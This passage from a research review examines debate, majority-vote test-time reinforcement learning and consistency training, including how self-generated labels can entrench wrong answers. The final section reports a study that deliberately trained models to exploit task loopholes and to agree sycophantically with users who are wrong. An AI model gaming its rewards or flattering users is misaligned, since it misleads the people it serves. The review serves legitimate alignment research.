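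As Shin acknowledges, the inequality need not hold if the debater can reread the evidence, and many debates allow this. Wang and Yang's second prompt, which follows the protocol of Du and colleagues, includes the original question with the responses, so any evidence in the question is available in both rounds. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) designed DebateCV for checking claims. In its original version, both debaters receive the same evidence and must use it to defend their positions over several rounds. If Shin's version works the same way, the theorem does not apply to its main example. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) describes another debate that the theorem does not cover, in which models evaluating a summary go over the source document at each stage.

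Even where the theorem applies, it allows the information to stay the same. If two messages differ only in wording unrelated to the evidence, merging them loses no information about the evidence. Shin's claim that some information must be lost whenever different sets of messages can lead to the same result in the next round is therefore not true in general. The theorem also doesn't establish whether an argument is sound, because a response could copy out all the evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it.

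DebateCV's low score may simply result from its debate format, which has one debater support the claim and the other refute it. At least one must therefore argue for a position that the evidence does not favor. If the score covers both sides' arguments, this will lower it even when both debaters have the passages.

### Does sending the evidence again help?

In Shin's experiment, adding retrieved evidence to a debate did not raise the evidence score, which was 0.204 with retrieval and 0.213 for SocraSynth. The score was higher when a model had to use the evidence to check answers. In Shin's own protocol, one instance gives its reasoning, a second questions its weak points, and a third checks the answers against the passages. This protocol scored 0.343, almost the same as a single response.

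However, most of the advantage over debate does not depend on rereading the evidence. When the model questioned itself without going back to the passages, it scored 0.308. Checking the passages raised that score by 0.035 and increased accuracy from 35.3% to 48.2%. For these claims, a single response was still more than ten points more accurate than the checking protocol, and it also did better than any of the debates.

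In another design, *Tool-MAD* (2026), debaters search for new documents in every round, and a program scores how accurately each answer reflects them. The debate ends when the answers agree and score high enough, or after a fixed number of rounds, when a judge decides. Wan and colleagues propose a shared record of the evidence that debaters would have to preserve, but have not tested it. Shin's protocol needs further testing because its FEVER version checked claims against evidence the model had written itself.

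## What happens when models are trained to agree with themselves?

Voting and debate produce an agreed answer but leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model on the agreed answer, so that it is more likely to give that answer in a single response. This training needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for problems that nobody has solved. But without a key, nothing in the training corrects the model when the agreed answer is wrong.

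### How a vote becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves but without their answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program takes the most common answer as the label.
3. Samples that give this answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.
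4. Training on 32 of the samples makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely.

The updated model then votes again, so the labels can change from round to round. The table gives the accuracy of a single response before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
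| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Later work found gains of similar size. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) trained seven models on mathematics and science questions, covering 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Training on the majority answer raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points over the untrained model.

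Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. If mathematical ability were its only limit, it would have done best on the easiest problems. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, so many may have been cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. Better formatting is less likely to explain the large gains of a model that already reasons well, such as a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

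The trained models also did better than the votes that supplied their first labels. After training, a single response from the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 points higher on AMC than the original model's vote over 16 samples. If training affected each question separately, it would only strengthen wrong majorities, and the model could not outperform the original vote. Learning from some questions must therefore help the model answer others. Consistent with this, Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark raised accuracy on the rest.

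The method works on AIME even though only 37% of the first labels were right. The paper's explanation is that a wrong label still gives most samples the correct reward. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and ten samples give 33 three times, 15 once and six other numbers once each. The label is 33, the most common answer. The six other numbers correctly earn 0, and only the three 33s and the single 15 get the wrong reward. Counted this way, 92% of the rewards on AIME were right at the start of training.

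That figure overstates how well the method works, because the errors fall on the samples that matter most. In the example, training reinforces only 33, which makes 15 less likely along with the scattered answers. Training on a question with a wrong label can still teach the model useful habits, such as finishing within the limit, but it makes the model less likely to give its own right answer.

### When the majority is wrong

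The damage is clearest on a question with two possible answers that the model gets right 40% of the time. With 64 samples, the majority label is wrong about 95% of the time. Suppose it is wrong in every round and each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer:

| Rounds of training | Samples with the right answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% |
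| 3 | 8% | 92% |
| 4 | 4% | 96% |

Agreement rises as accuracy falls, so anyone who tracked only agreement would think training was going well. On a question the model initially gets right 60% of the time, the same process would usually push accuracy towards 100%.

Drawing more samples does not help, because a larger vote only selects the model's most likely answer more reliably. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound which implies that, with 256 samples, the label in this example would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

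A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states that if training maximizes the majority reward by gradient ascent, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong. In the extreme case, a model could earn full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

The result needs some conditions. The vote must keep selecting the answer that was most likely at the start, which a small sample does not guarantee, and updates from other questions must not change the model's preference. The usual training objective also includes a penalty, with strength *λ*, for moving away from the original model. If the reward always goes to the same answer, the best policy under that objective has

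new odds = old odds × exp(1/*λ*)

With *λ* = 0.5, an answer that starts at 60% would stop at about 92%. It would therefore converge to 100% only if the penalty vanished, though the difference hardly matters when the penalty is small.

### How often right answers disappear

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three small models and two mathematics benchmarks, it classified 44.5% of problems as solvable from the start, 21.6% as degraded by training and only 0.7% as learned.

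Comparing the last two figures exaggerates the harm, because "learned" covers only problems that went from unsolved to solved. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, but only 0.4% of the problems counted as learned. Most of the gain came from problems the model could already sometimes solve and, after training, answered correctly more often.

The harm varied greatly between models. On MATH, training degraded performance on 53.8% of problems for Llama 3.2 3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the model's overall accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If accuracy on all the degraded problems had fallen to near zero, overall accuracy could not have exceeded about 46%. Either accuracy on many of those problems fell only partway, or the reported score comes from an earlier point in training.

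Lin, Kuai and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the period before a right answer vanishes. Among the Llama model's MATH problems that ended degraded or wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. Some decline is inevitable because these problems were selected for ending badly. But the two-answer example doesn't explain a decline from such a high starting share, since a right majority would normally grow in that example. The researchers suggest that training on hard problems erodes answers to easier ones.

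To detect the window without an answer key, they track how often the majority answer changes:

flip rate = (1/*W*) Σₛ 1[*ŷ*ₛ ≠ *ŷ*ₛ₋₁]

Here *ŷ*ₛ is the majority answer at step *s*, and the sum covers the last *W* steps. If the majority answer goes from 15 to 33, back to 15, to 33 again and then stays at 33, three of the four steps are flips. For the Llama model on MATH, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. The collapse also came before test accuracy visibly fell. However, a low flip rate shows only that the majority answer has settled, and it may have settled on the right answer.

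### How well do the remedies work?

Most remedies try to keep minority answers from disappearing or make the model learn less from a doubtful vote. TTRL-Guard, by Lin, Kuai and colleagues, reduces rewards while the majority answer keeps changing and gives a small reward to minority answers that make up at least a quarter of the samples. It also skips some updates on contested questions once they have settled.

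Du, Huang and Li (2026) present a method called DARE in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. It gives every common answer a reward that grows with its share of the samples and the model's confidence, and adds a bonus for rare answers in which the model is confident. DARE would give some credit to a right answer that appears in four samples even when a wrong one appears in seven.

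That credit may have less effect than it appears to. GRPO, the training algorithm in most of these studies, subtracts the average reward for a question and usually divides by the standard deviation. After that division, if there are only two distinct answers, rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same effect as 1 and 0. DARE can reverse the direction of training only if the model is more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

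Zhang, Yao and colleagues look at the reasoning instead, with a method called CoVo that measures how likely each sampled answer is after each step of a response. It favors responses whose steps point to their own final answer early and keep pointing to it. In their tests, correct responses showed this pattern far more often than wrong ones. The reward may encourage coherence between reasoning and answer, but it could work against faithfulness, because in the early-answering probe of Lanham and colleagues, an answer that is settled early is a sign that the later steps were unnecessary.

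The table compares each method with ordinary majority-vote training. The averages cover different benchmarks, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Model | Majority-vote training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL-Guard | Llama 3.2 3B | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| TTRL-Guard | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| TTRL-Guard | Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.7% |
| DARE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6% | 42.2% |
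| DARE | Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 48.6% |
| CoVo | Llama 3.2 3B | 45.3% | 45.6% |
| CoVo | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5% | 64.0% |

The DARE averages here come from the individual benchmark scores. Du, Huang and Li report averages about two points higher for both methods, so the gain is the same. TTRL-Guard also cut the share of degraded problems for the Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0%, reducing but not eliminating the harm it was designed to address.

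Mehrish and Vascon's method, CoRE, links samples that give the same answer, with stronger links where the reasoning is similar and the model is confident. The answer of the most tightly linked group becomes the training label. Eight correct samples can outweigh 24 wrong ones, but if the model is no more confident in the correct ones, their links must be about 3.3 times as strong as those between the wrong ones. CoRE's average gain over the untrained models was 21.7 points, only 1.3 more than that of majority-vote training. The largest difference was on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 23.5% to 21.2% and CoRE raised it to 28.7%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of that model, CoRE scored four points lower than majority-vote training. GPQA's questions have four options, so several of these scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

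Wang, Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously on questions where the vote is close. Across five models and six benchmarks, their method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 cases. They do not try to correct decisive wrong majorities, which cannot be told apart from decisive right ones without outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a stricter rule that uses only strong majorities as positive labels and adds negative labels to rule out other answers, but it would still accept a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

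Outside information can keep a model from reinforcing its own errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next, and uses external tools to check answers before rewarding them. The training then no longer relies on agreement alone, but this works only where a tool can check the answer.

### Training on the outcome of a debate

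The label can also come from a debate. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025), several models debate a question, and a single model then earns a reward for matching the group's final answer and using the required format. The trained model replaces its earlier version in the group, and the cycle repeats up to five times. The aim is to get the benefit of a debate from a single model, which runs faster than the group.

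Such training increases agreement. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the share of questions on which all three debaters ended with the same answer rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Over the same period, the share of responses that a program could not read fell from 11% to 0.6%. If unreadable responses occurred independently, that drop alone would have raised full agreement only to about 19%, so the debaters' answers must also have become more alike.

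Higher agreement is weak evidence of higher accuracy here, because the training rewards agreement directly. The labels also carry over the faults of the debates. Batra and colleagues found that debates tend to reinforce a wrong majority, and a model trained on those outcomes would learn the same mistakes.

Other work trains models to debate well. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to prepare reasoning models to read and use one another's responses. In the older, adversarial kind of debate, the winner gets the reward. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win arguments about long texts in front of a judge model. The judge answered questions more accurately when the debaters had this training. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve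 the judge's accuracy, which suggests that the benefit comes from having an opponent with a reason to expose mistakes.

### Consistency between questions as a goal

All the training so far compares answers to the same question. Pres and colleagues argue for a different target, the relations between answers to different questions. They start from the observation that ordinary training scores each response separately and so cannot detect a contradiction between two of them. For a pair of prompts *x*₁ and *x*₂ with answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, they define a score

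*φ* = 1[*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) → *S*(*y*₁, *y*₂)] − 1

*R* is a relation between the prompts, and *S* is the relation that their answers should have when *R* holds. The score is 0 if the answers satisfy this rule and −1 if they break it. Training adds the average score, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the model's ordinary objective.

To reduce sycophancy, for example, *R* would pick out two versions of a question that differ only in the opinion the user expresses, and *S* would require the same answer to both. For facts, *R* would pick out statements that contradict each other and *S* would forbid the model to call both true, and neither rule needs an answer key.

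Such rules can expose mistakes that voting cannot. If a model always answers 26 to 4 × 6, every vote will return 26, but the model breaks the rule if it also answers 24 to 6 + 6 + 6 + 6. The rule alone does not determine which answer should change, and a model could satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer to both.

Pres and colleagues propose extending the idea to faithfulness. If a chain of thought names a fact as decisive, changing that fact in the prompt should change the answer as the reasoning implies. A developer could reward the model for passing this test. Majority-vote training, by contrast, rewards only the final answer, as did the reinforcement learning that made contradictions between reasoning and answers more common.

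Their paper argues for a research program, reports no experiments of its own, and acknowledges several objections. A model can satisfy many rules by becoming vague or overcautious, since one that always says "I don't know" never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues therefore want to combine the score with rewards for useful, specific answers. Strict rules might also make a model rigid where context should matter. More speculatively, strong pressure to be consistent could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it pursue a harmful goal coherently. Pres and colleagues reply that a model whose behavior matches its descriptions of itself would be easier to audit, but they accept that consistent behavior does not guarantee honesty.

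### Can consistency training make sycophancy worse?

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether training models to agree with themselves can strengthen bad behavior. They deliberately trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, producing 108 flawed models. Some exploited loopholes in their tasks, and others were sycophantic, agreeing with users who were wrong. A sycophantic model might, for instance, confirm a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

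The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In one, the model learned from whichever of three responses it had the most confidence in. In another, it learned to answer a prompt containing a biasing remark the same way it had answered the prompt without the remark. All seven took their training targets from the model itself, though none used a plain majority vote.

Exploiting loopholes became less common in 63% of runs, while sycophancy became less common in only 25%. Africa and Mani suggest that training on a model's own outputs removes varied behavior and strengthens consistent behavior. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, whereas the ways of exploiting loopholes differed widely. Similarly, majority-vote training does the most harm when the wrong answers are all alike.

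A control supports part of this account. When the models trained on a single response to each prompt, with no selection or revision, sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points). It rose by 4.2 points when they trained on their most confident responses and by 7.8 when they trained on their own revisions.

The result may not apply to the models that most people use. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier researchers had used the method with paired prompts to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before consistency training. An ordinary model usually answers soundly when the user expresses no opinion, so training it to copy that answer teaches it to resist the user's mistake.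 Their flawed models often responded sycophantically even to the neutral prompt, so they learned to copy sycophantic answers.
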